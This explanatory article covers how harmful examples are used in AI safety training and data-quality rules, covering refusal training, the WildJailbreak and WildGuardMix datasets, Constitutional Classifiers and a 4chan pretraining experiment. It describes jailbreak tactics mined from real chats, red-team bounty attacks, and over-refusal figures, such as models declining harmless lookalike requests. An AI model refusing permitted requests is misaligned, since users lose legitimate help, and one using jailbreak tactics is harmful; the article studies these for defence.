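# Harmful examples in AI safety training and the rules on data quality

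## How safety training uses harmful examples and what data quality rules ask for

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, the first and longer stage, the model learns to predict the next word fragment in a very large corpus, mostly web pages, code and scientific writing. The resulting model can continue a recipe or a racist rant, because the web contains plenty of both. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn this predictor into an assistant. They fine-tune it on example conversations, then adjust it by rewarding better answers over worse ones.

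Developers usually also use post-training to teach a model what to decline. They do this with harmful examples, meaning training items that contain or request harmful, toxic or false content. Laws and standards on training data call for data that is accurate, representative and low in harmful content, but most of their drafters did not have this use of harmful examples in mind.

*Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 372 studies, sorts harmful content into four overlapping types: toxic content, harassment, offensive language and bias. Such content can be explicit, as with slurs, or it can work through sarcasm, euphemism or shared background knowledge, in which case it may contain no word that a simple filter would catch. Developers' own lists are broader. Google's list in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) includes child sexual abuse material, sexually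 explicit content and instructions for causing real-world harm.

### One harmful request, three uses

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write threatening messages to a neighbour. Developers can use that one request in three ways.

Refusal training fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with answers that decline them. It needs surprisingly few such pairs. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) mixed 1,000 harmful prompts, each with a refusal written by GPT-4o, into 20,000 ordinary pairs of instructions and answers, and fine-tuned three small open models on the mixture. Two of the three then refused more than 90% of harmful test prompts. Researchers often report this result as an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests a model complies with, which was under 10% for those two models.

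The cost showed up elsewhere. The models also declined more than 20% of prompts that merely look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (that is, how to stop a running program). Declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is over-refusal, and Lu and colleagues trace it to the way fine-tuning spreads from one prompt to another. Training on a harmful prompt x with a refusal raises the probability of a refusal on some other prompt x′ roughly in proportion to a similarity score K:

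ΔP(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K is high when the two prompts change the model's parameters in the same direction. Refusal training could not work unless refusals spread beyond the training prompts, since 1,000 prompts cover very little of what people might ask. But K between harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes was high and stayed high throughout fine-tuning, so the refusals spread to the lookalikes too. During training, the smallest model's probability of refusing even a plain question about hurricanes rose to about 10%. Lu and colleagues measured K on only 25 prompts of each kind, though the pattern fits the refusal rates.

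Safety training can pair a harmful request with an answer other than a flat refusal. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes a recipe in which an already tuned model explains how and why a request is harmful, and that explanation becomes the answer to imitate. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA paired prompts about self-harm with templates that encourage suicide prevention, then filtered the answers with a content-safety classifier.

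Such classifiers also learn from harmful examples. For a toxicity classifier, which scores text as harmful or harmless, the request about the neighbour becomes a record containing the text and a label. *RSafe* (2025) describes ToxicChat as a set of more than 10,000 prompts from a public chatbot demo, each with a yes-or-no toxicity label and a separate mark for jailbreak attempts (prompts crafted to get around a model's safety training). WildGuardTest has separate labels for a harmful prompt, a harmful response and a refusal.

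People who label training examples disagree about which ones are harmful. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to relabel prompts from WildGuardMix, a large safety dataset. They used prompts to which a trained classifier gave a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. The annotators' labels matched the originals on 72% of these prompts. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.55. Because the prompts were chosen for their difficulty, the 28% mismatch is not an estimate of the error rate in the whole dataset. It suggests that labels are least reliable on borderline cases, where they matter most for training a classifier.

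For some categories, people should not write harmful examples by hand. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) uses machine-generated examples where real ones are scarce, legally restricted or unsafe for annotators to produce.

Developers also use harmful requests as test questions, giving them to a model without an answer and examining its response. A collection of requests written or generated to provoke harmful behaviour is called a red-team corpus, and developers use such corpora for both training and testing. The tests in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open family of models, include WildJailbreak, which has both harmful and harmless prompts; a classifier judges the answers. The harmless prompts are essential for detecting models that refuse too much. One comparison model, K2-V2, scored 99.6% on the harmful prompts but only 5.7% on the harmless ones, because it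 refused nearly everything on this test. Olmo's own 32-billion-parameter reasoning model rose from 25.6% to 71.7% on the harmful prompts between versions 3.0 and 3.1, but fell from 99.7% to 92.3% on the harmless ones.

Teams often reuse each other's red-team corpora and so inherit the definitions of harm used to build them. Some people interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reported finding labelling errors in corpora they had reused. One participant used OpenAI's moderation tool to search existing conversations, then kept only the prompts whose answers Meta's Llama Guard classifier had marked as harmful, so the contents of that corpus depended on both companies' definitions of harm.

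### Filtering first, then putting some of it back

Developers in 2026 commonly filter harmful text out of the pretraining corpus and then bring selected harmful material back in post-training, two steps that look contradictory.

Data filtering means removing documents, or parts of them, that a word list or classifier flags. It is hard for outsiders to tell how thoroughly developers do this. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports and found eight strategies, from lists of banned websites to toxicity classifiers. They also list ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude, whose reports mention no strategy, and they criticize recent reports for tending to describe filtering in a generic sentence or two.

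Reflection, an American AI company, gives more detail than most in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam, a model whose parameters anyone can download, was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Reflection removed near-duplicate text, filtered out "not safe for work" content and scrubbed sensitive personal information. The filter was fairly coarse, because Reflection plans to introduce detection tailored to individual harms only in future models.

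Reflection then brought harmful material back for safety training. It trained a separate copy of the pretrained model for safety and alignment, and later merged that copy's behaviour into the final model. Safety items made up 1.6% of the copy's fine-tuning data and included direct harmful requests, jailbreak attempts, and harmless requests that look harmful. The team built the set in rounds. In each round, it trained a model, generated prompts to make the model comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, and added the prompts that worked to the data before training again.

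The answers came from a model that had Reflection's safety policy in its instructions. A judge model removed answers that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones, and another model rewrote the reasoning in the remaining answers to remove recitations of the policy. The policy was absent during training, so the model had to learn to reason about safety without it. Some of the conversations contain harmful content in earlier turns. Reflection trained only on the last turn, in which the assistant recovers and declines. The harmful text is part of the training example, but the model isn't trained to produce it, whereas in pretraining a model learns to predict whatever the document contains.

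Next came reinforcement learning, in which a judge scores the model's own attempts. Reflection used five harmful tasks for every harmless one. To pass, the model had to answer harmless requests and either refuse harmful ones or pivot to something safe. The familiar trade-off appeared again, with refusals of harmful requests rising by 8.3% in relative terms and answers to harmless ones falling by 10.5%. The merger afterwards partly reversed both changes. On Reflection's own tests, the released model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones.

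Other developers follow a similar order. Google filtered certain personal and other sensitive information out of the training data for Gemma 4, and did further safety work during training and post-training. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA wrote an explicit policy for responses to safety-sensitive prompts and also used a classifier to remove unsafe training answers.

### Four data qualities and three kinds of "bad data"

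Rules on data usually include four quality standards. Accurate data is free from errors. Complete data has all the components the task needs, adequately recorded. Relevant data suits the task. Representative data matches the people and situations the system will be used with, in the respects that matter.

All four have a basis in European Union law on AI or personal data, according to Wang, Groth and colleagues (2026) in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*. They interviewed fourteen practitioners, including data scientists, engineers and compliance staff, and found a persistent gap between these legal principles and daily engineering work. The practitioners mostly worked on things like fraud prediction and property prices. The principles are even harder to apply to a dataset of threats and slurs, partly because people use "bad data" to mean three different things.

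Some preference datasets have labels that are wrong for teaching refusals. Preference training shows a model two answers to the same prompt and makes the "chosen" answer more likely relative to the "rejected" one. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used a judge model to check two popular preference datasets. The judge rated 82.2% of the chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected answers in HH-RLHF safe. The exact figures depend on the judge, but the mismatch arises because "chosen" in PKU-SafeRLHF means only the safer of two answers, both of which may be harmful, and "rejected" in HH-RLHF means less helpful. These labels are reasonable for other purposes. Kumar and colleagues call the PKU-SafeRLHF labels "effectively inverted", which is a slight overstatement, since a bad answer should rank above a worse one, but such a pair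 still teaches the model to prefer a harmful answer. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem in their refusal experiment by taking only the prompts from HH-RLHF and having GPT-4o write new answers.

In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open models on a mixture of truthful questions and answers and 1,611 debunked claims, each labelled false and paired with its correction. The false claims made up about 5% of the mixture. Average accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, and the models rejected 76.0% of false claims they had not seen in training, up from 45.8%. When the researchers raised the share of false claims to 20% for one model, its TruthfulQA score was no better than at 10%, and its general knowledge score fell to about three points below its starting level.

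Clear labelling matters more, because without it, Raza and colleagues warn, "immunization becomes poison". A separate experiment illustrates the risk. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated an invented fact as true, and the model went on to use the invention in related tasks. When the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles, its answers barely changed, except on some claims that contradicted basic science. This suggests that warning a model after training is a poor substitute for labelling the training item itself.

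Some items contain harmful text that is correctly labelled harmful, such as the request about the neighbour with "harmful" in the label column or a refusal underneath. The text is unpleasant but the item is accurate, so deleting it would make a safety dataset less complete without correcting any error.

Of the three kinds of item, only the wrongly labeled one is clearly a defect. A developer may want the other two in the data and pay to get them.

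*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the evidence on filtering training data as mixed. Removing whole fields of science or engineering from the data seems to build lasting safeguards, while filtering aimed at simple propensities (tendencies such as being toxic or complying with harmful requests) does not.

How do the rules apply to a dataset full of correctly labelled harmful examples, when EU law requires training data to be as free of errors as possible and China sets a five per cent limit on harmful content?

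## A red-team corpus for refusals and classifiers: WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak

Most developers keep their safety data private, so outsiders can only guess how a data quality rule would apply to it. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak are two large public datasets. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, the University of Washington and other universities released both in June 2024, with papers that include counts of their contents.

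The datasets are old by the field's standards, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote much of their text, but developers still train on them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, post-trained their models on the Olmo 3 mixture of 2.15 million conversations. About 150,000 of these (7%) are safety examples from WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak and CoCoNot, another 2024 dataset, which covers requests an assistant should not simply carry out. Their preference data had 270,000 pairs of answers, including 26,000 safety pairs from the same three sources. Tice and colleagues point out that this material is mostly about misuse, such as toxicity and dangerous capabilities, and that little of it concerns AI systems that deceive people or seek power.

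### What the records contain

A WildJailbreak record is a request paired with the answer a model should give. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), the paper behind the dataset, lists four types of request:

| | Harmful | Harmless lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 50,050 | 50,050 |
| Disguised as or like a jailbreak | 82,728 | 78,706 |

GPT-4 wrote the direct harmful requests across 13 risk categories, and GPT-3.5 wrote a refusal for each. GPT-4 also wrote direct harmless requests that share keywords with harmful ones or touch on a sensitive topic, such as a request for legitimate sites with copyright-free ebooks. GPT-3.5 answered these harmless requests.

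To create the disguised versions, the researchers extracted about 5,700 distinct tactics that users had tried for getting around refusals in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two public collections of real chatbot conversations. Language models then rewrote the direct requests using two to seven of these tactics at a time. The researchers paired each disguised harmful request with the refusal from its direct counterpart.

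Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones make up 49% of WildJailbreak's 261,534 records. By design, none of the answers are harmful, so all the harmful text is in the requests.

WildGuardMix includes harmful answers because it is meant to train a classifier. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes 86,759 training items and a test set with 5,299 human-labelled items. Nearly 49,000 of the training items contain only a request and a label for whether it is harmful. The other 38,000 also have a response, with labels for whether the response is harmful and whether it is a refusal. The refusal label is needed to detect over-refusal, because a correct answer to the Python question and a needless refusal of it would both be labelled harmless.

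Most of the responses come in pairs. Each of 17,821 synthetic requests has one response that complies and one that refuses, so a classifier cannot judge a response from the request alone. About 10,500 of these responses comply with a harmful request.

The 13 harm categories fall into four groups: privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. Stereotypes and discrimination is the largest named category, with 6,343 synthetic training items, and material harm from misinformation is the smallest, with 1,482. Another 7,653 items fall under "other harms". About 37% of the training set consists of synthetic items with harmless requests, most of which resemble harmful ones. Neither dataset resembles real chatbot traffic, and whether a deliberately balanced dataset can count as representative is partly a legal question.

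GPT-4 supplied or checked most of the training labels. When people relabelled a sample of 500 items, they agreed with GPT-4 on 95% of the refusal labels and 92% of the labels for harmful requests, but on only 82% of the labels for harmful responses. The human annotators of the test set also agreed with each other least on harmful responses. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two people, was 0.72 on refusals, 0.55 on harmful requests and 0.50 on harmful responses. A majority vote settled most disputes. A rule that calls for error-free labels is therefore hard to apply to harmful responses, the label that matters most here, because three careful people often disagree about which label is correct.

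### Why safety training needs harmful text

Refusal training minimises a simple loss:

L = −log π(y | x) = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is a harmful request, y is the refusal, yₜ is the refusal's t-th token, and π is the probability the model assigns. Lowering L makes the refusal more likely after that request. The training data must include x because a developer who trained on refusals alone, or on refusals paired with ordinary requests, would get a model that refuses everything. The sum covers only the refusal's tokens, so the loss doesn't train the model to write harmful requests. Some developers also write refusals into the pretraining text.

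Preference training needs a second answer to compare with the good one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a widely used method, DPO, which needs no reinforcement learning. Its loss is:

L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ) ]

- x is the request, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one.
- π is the model in training, and π₀ is a frozen copy from before this stage, called the reference model.
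- β sets how strongly training holds π close to π₀.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- E is the average over all the pairs in the dataset.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out where this comes from. Suppose a reward r(x, y) measures how good an answer is, and we want the model that earns the most reward without straying far from π₀. That model is

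π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). The method assumes that a judge prefers y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ). Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the subtraction, and the loss above is what remains.

The loss compares a preferred answer with a rejected one, so it can't be computed without both. The rejected answer to a harmful request is often the harmful answer, while the rejected answer to a harmless request that looks harmful can be a needless refusal. At the start of training π equals π₀, both ratios are 1, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. When the rejected answer is harmful, the loss falls as that answer becomes less likely relative to the refusal. The model therefore trains directly on the harmful text,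 but in a way that lowers its probability.

The rejected answer doesn't have to be harmful. *Olmo 3* paired good answers with answers from a weaker model, and Tice and colleagues did the same. A weak model may comply with a harmful request or refuse it clumsily, so the number of harmful answers among the 26,000 safety pairs depends on how often the model complied. Some preference sets label their harmful examples. In *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on Portuguese-language models, 8,275 of 28,437 preference pairs (29%) are labelled "harmful".

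The case for including harmful text in training data is simplest for a classifier that judges responses. If every training response were harmless, the classifier could get a perfect training score by always answering "harmless".

### Removing harmful or harmless items

*WildTeaming at Scale* tested what each part of WildJailbreak contributes. The researchers first removed refusals from a set of 300,000 general examples, because some answers began by refusing and then complied. They fine-tuned Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, on this set plus 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak, 50,000 of each type. They then repeated the training without parts of WildJailbreak.

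| Safety data added | Complies with direct harmful requests | Complies with disguised harmful requests | Refuses disguised harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Harmful only, direct and disguised | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Direct only, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Direct harmful only | 5.0% | 58.2% | 2.0% |
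| Disguised only, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Disguised harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 54.8% |

A model trained on disguised harmful requests without harmless lookalikes refused more than half of disguised harmless requests. Apparently it had learned to refuse requests because they were disguised. Adding the lookalikes to the training data nearly eliminated refusals of harmless requests but raised compliance with disguised harmful ones by about 1.5 percentage points.

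The lookalikes also seem to have helped models refuse harmful requests. In all three comparisons, models trained with them complied with direct harmful requests less often than models trained without them. When all the safety data was disguised, for example, compliance fell from 32.1% to 20.8%. Training on both harmful requests and harmless lookalikes may help a model tell them apart, though some of these differences are small enough to be noise.

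A model trained only on direct requests still complied with 57.5% of the disguised harmful ones. As in the experiment by Lu and colleagues, a small amount of safety data (here 2,000 items) brought a large improvement. But it took up to 60,000 items, mixed with 150,000 general examples, for the model to respond properly to more than 95% of harmful and harmless requests, both direct and disguised.

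The researchers also tried older public safety data, including the preferred answers from HH-RLHF and Safe-RLHF. The resulting model complied with 66.0% of direct harmful requests, up from 59.1% with no safety data. *WildTeaming at Scale* suggests that "preferred" in those datasets means only that an answer was better than the alternative, the labelling problem Kumar and colleagues later measured.

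The near-perfect scores on disguised requests deserve some suspicion, because the same process generated the training and test requests, and the harmless test set has only 250 of them. On a separate collection of jailbreaks written by people, the full WildJailbreak mixture cut the attack success rate from 66.0% to 14.0%, which is a large gain but still well above 1.7%. Training on one dataset and testing on the other does not fully solve the problem of similar training and test data. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) notes that WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak both draw on WildChat, so a classifier may benefit from a familiar style. In that paper, performance dropped modestly on the 412 WildJailbreak prompts that differed most from WildGuardMix.

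Rao and colleagues removed whole sources from WildGuardMix, harmful and harmless items together, so their results can't separate the two. Removing the disguised synthetic items lowered the classifier's F1 score on disguised requests from 85.5 to 77.1. (F1 combines how many harmful items a classifier catches with how often its alarms are correct; 100 is perfect.)

The WildGuard paper also compares refusal training with a classifier on the same disguised test requests. Without either protection, the open chat model Tulu 2 complied with 79.8% of the harmful requests. A version with refusal training on WildJailbreak complied with 2.3% and refused 1.2% of the harmless requests. Tulu 2 with the WildGuard classifier as a filter did about as well, complying with 2.4% of the harmful requests and refusing 0.4% of the harmless ones. Using both methods reduced compliance to 0.7% but raised refusals of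 harmless requests to 1.7%.

In principle, a detector could work without harmful examples by flagging text that differs from ordinary safe text. *Trust The Typical* (2026) reports that a detector that treats harmful prompts as outliers beat WildGuard on WildGuardMix. But every disguised prompt counted as harmful in that test, even the harmless ones, so a detector could score well by flagging the harmless prompts that WildGuardMix includes to prevent false alarms.

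### Classifiers trained on synthetic harmful text

Anthropic took the synthetic approach further in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which describes classifiers built to stop people from extracting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a chatbot. The researchers start with a "constitution", a written list of harmful and harmless topics. A helpful-only model, trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, writes requests on these topics and then answers them. Another model removes any accidental refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating, paraphrasing and applying known jailbreaks, and they add ordinary harmless text from contractors. If a new threat appears, they can edit the list and generate a new dataset.

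One classifier screens the user's request. Another scores the chatbot's answer token by token, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got it to answer all ten with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype was unusable because it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site.

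An improved version, covering only chemical weapons, was far more practical. The success rate of test jailbreaks fell from 86% to under 5%, while refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%. The false alarms mainly affected people asking about advanced chemistry. The classifiers flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a difficult science test, but only 1.5% of those in MMLU, a more general one.

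Sharma and colleagues credit the lower false-alarm rate partly to a much longer list of harmless topics. In a separate test, adding synthetic text on harmless topics improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the training data already included ordinary harmless text. A classifier that cleanly separates harmful requests from similar harmless ones can use a stricter threshold without blocking too many people.

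Automatically generated attacks helped in the prototype, but the researchers left them out of the improved version. Many of the supposedly harmless ones were so similar to the harmful categories that they made the training data noisier.

The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), uses the same kind of synthetic data but takes less compute to run. It checks every conversation with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activations as the chatbot writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which reads the request and the answer together.

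Each conversation used to train the probe has one label, but a harmful answer usually starts with harmless words, so a "harmful" label that is correct for the whole conversation is wrong for the answer's opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave more weight in the loss to the points where the probe is most confident of harm. The probe can then score a harmless opening as harmless with little penalty.

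Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. They found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design, a rate almost four times as high, although one vulnerability is weak evidence for the new system's rate. The new system's computing overhead is 3.5% of the older design's.

The reduction in false refusals is harder to judge. In a month-long trial, the new system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, which the paper compares with the 0.38% from 2025. But when the researchers retested the older design, it refused only 0.073%, and two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The protection is also incomplete. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme found jailbreaks that worked on all the questions against one of the intermediate designs, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

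### Where the synthetic text comes from

With synthetic data, developers don't have to collect real threats or pay people to write them. The generating model now produces most of the harmful content.

A model used to generate harmful training examples must comply with requests to write them. For one group of complicated requests in WildGuardMix, Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to write three of the four kinds of response. They used other models for the answers that complied with harmful requests, because GPT-4 refused too reliably. Anthropic used a helpful-only model, which a developer has to guard carefully.

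The model must also know enough to write realistic harmful text, and much of that knowledge comes from pretraining. If a developer thoroughly filtered a dangerous subject out of the pretraining corpus, the model would be safer but would probably produce worse training examples. A data quality audit of only the finished safety dataset would miss this dependence on the pretraining corpus.

Synthetic datasets still use material from real people. The disguises in WildJailbreak come from real users' attempts to get around refusals. Anthropic's researchers used WildChat conversations to set their classifiers' thresholds. For one test, Cunningham and colleagues used only attacks by people whose work had never been used to train the classifiers, which implies that other people's attacks had been.

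The best evidence that real examples remain useful comes from WildGuardMix. Only 1,888 of its training items, about 2%, are requests from the two collections of real conversations, and half of these are harmful. When Rao and colleagues removed them, the classifier's F1 score on ToxicChat, a set of real users' prompts, dropped by 10.3 points, even though tens of thousands of synthetic requests remained in the training set.

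## Adding 4chan posts to pretraining: the Olmo-1B experiment

A model's ability to recognise harmful text depends partly on how much of it the model read in pretraining. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, for which they trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each. For some of the models, they scored every document in the corpus with the Perspective API, a toxicity classifier trained on online forum comments, and removed those that scored above a threshold. They then fine-tuned the models to identify toxic text.

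Models trained on more strictly filtered data produced less toxic text but were worse at recognising it. They remained worse at this even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. On every recognition test, the best model was one trained on data from which a reverse filter had removed the *least* toxic documents.

Filtering also lowered question-answering scores on subjects unrelated to toxicity, by 2.7% on average at the strictest setting. That setting discarded 39% of the corpus, which may explain part of the drop. It can't explain all of it, because scores rose by 1.7% when the reverse filter discarded the least toxic 8%. Toxic documents in these corpora also scored higher for text quality than harmless ones, probably because many books contain strong language and erotic scenes.

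Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, questioned the apparent trade-off between a model that is often toxic and one that is bad at spotting toxicity. They argued that hardly anyone uses a model straight out of pretraining. Earlier research suggested that post-training bypasses a model's capacity for toxic text without removing it. If so, they reasoned, giving the model a clear concept of toxicity during pretraining might help, because post-training would then have something definite to suppress.

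### Twelve features in four dimensions

Each layer of a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called activations. Many concepts, or features, seem to correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. A model has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles, and some overlap.

Li and colleagues call the overlap entanglement. For feature i it is

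Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all other features j

where each v is a direction of length 1, so that the product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. A feature at right angles to all the others scores 0, and a feature that shares a line with another scores 1. The absolute value is there because a feature pointing the opposite way interferes just as much.

When toxicity is entangled with a harmless feature, steering against toxicity changes that feature too. Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. In outline, it replaces the activations h with h − αv, where v is the direction for toxicity and α is the steering strength. If the harmless feature has direction w, steering lowers it by α(v · w). With an overlap v · w of 0.8 and a strength of 10, the harmless feature falls by 8.

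Geometry limits how far apart the directions can be. With N features in M dimensions, the highest entanglement score must be at least

√( (N − M) / ((N − 1)M) )

Li and colleagues built a toy network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, for which the bound is √(8/44), or about 0.43. They trained it on sequences from three simple generators, each cycling through four states, and counted each of the 12 possible sequences as a feature. One generator supplied less data than the other two. They varied its share and trained the network ten times at each setting.

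The features from the scarce generator were the most entangled. As their share of the data grew, their entanglement fell sharply towards that of the other features, which was around 0.8, far above the theoretical minimum.

By analogy, toxicity is a rare feature in a cleaned corpus. The model's representation of it overlaps with those of unrelated concepts, so strongly suppressing toxicity damages them too. The toy network offers only limited support for this, because it shows a rare feature becoming about as distinct as the common ones in a tiny network trained on meaningless sequences. For real language models, Li and colleagues used a less direct measure.

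### From no 4chan to 25%

The main experiment used Olmo-1B, a small, early model in the open Olmo family. The clean text came from C4, a filtered corpus of web pages, and the toxic text came from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted discussion. Li and colleagues kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds.

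The experiment kept the clean text constant, so no model could do worse for lack of it. But the models with more 4chan data also trained on more text overall, and no comparison model trained on an equal amount of harmless forum chat. This makes it hard to separate the effect of toxicity from the effect of informal, argumentative writing.

Adding 4chan data hardly changed general ability. At equal token counts, accuracy on the general knowledge exam MMLU rose from 31.2% with no 4chan data to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. Guessing would score about 25%, so none of these models did well. The average on eight other benchmarks stayed between 51% and 52%.

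To test whether the models had a clearer concept of toxicity, Li and colleagues used linear probes, like the one in Anthropic's newer classifier system. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a model's activations, w · h + b. If the sign of that sum reliably separates toxic from harmless text, the model represents the difference in a form that steering can use. They trained a probe on each of Olmo-1B's 384 attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another), using 8,960 human-rated texts from ToxiGen, a dataset about 13 demographic groups.

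Average probe accuracy was only about one point higher in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the clean model (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The 4chan model also had more heads with high accuracy, a more useful difference because steering acts on just those heads. The researchers also counted toxic words among the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction, and found about 6 for the clean model and 11 for the 4chan model.

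### Steering the models away from toxicity

Li and colleagues steered 30 heads in each model at three strengths. They gave the models 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of unfinished texts that tend to draw toxic continuations. The Perspective API scored the outputs from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more toxic text.

Steering can make a model worse at language, so the researchers also measured its average loss per token on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

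| Pretraining data | Treatment | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
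| 10% 4chan | Prompt asking for respectful text | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model on both tests without steering, but less toxic at every steering strength.

Comparing the two models at the same strength is misleading, though, because medium and strong steering did more damage to the 4chan model. Strong steering raised its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, so the typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell by almost half. A model that writes less coherently may also write less recognisable abuse. Comparing rows with similar losses is fairer.

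On ToxiGen, the 4chan model is much less toxic than the clean model. With medium steering it scored 8.19 at a loss of 2.85, while the clean model with strong steering scored 19.82 at 2.88. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the same two setups scored 14.28 and 13.33, so the 4chan model has no advantage. With lighter steering it does slightly better than the clean model on that test, scoring 20.09 at a loss of 2.65 against 20.41 at 2.72.

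Real Toxicity Prompts is probably a better test than ToxiGen. Li and colleagues chose the 10% mixture because it had the lowest steered toxicity on ToxiGen, which makes its ToxiGen scores look slightly better than they should. They also trained their probes on ToxiGen text.

The losses also don't fit well with the proposed mechanism. If toxicity were less entangled in the 4chan model, the same intervention should do less unintended damage. The same nominal strength may amount to a stronger intervention in that model, since its toxicity also fell far more at each setting. Measuring entanglement directly would help settle this.

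Still, weak steering of the 4chan model beat two earlier methods that label every pretraining text with its toxicity, on both tests and at a lower loss. Even a plain request for respectful text worked better on the 4chan model than on the clean model, whose score on Real Toxicity Prompts barely changed.

### Fine-tuning, DPO and the rebound

Most developers rely on fine-tuning and preference training to control a model's behavior, so it matters whether the benefit extends to these methods as well as steering. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their models on general instruction data and, separately, tested preference training with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preference pairs mostly about helpfulness.

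| Share of 4chan | ToxiGen, fine-tuned | Real Toxicity Prompts, fine-tuned | ToxiGen, DPO | Real Toxicity Prompts, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 38.86 | 29.67 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 33.91 | 19.85 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 27.45 | 13.02 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 26.88 | 13.19 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 29.34 | 15.97 |

The 4chan data helped DPO a lot but fine-tuning very little. With 10% 4chan data, DPO reached 13.02 on Real Toxicity Prompts, about the same as strong steering on the clean model, at a much lower loss (2.73 against 2.88).

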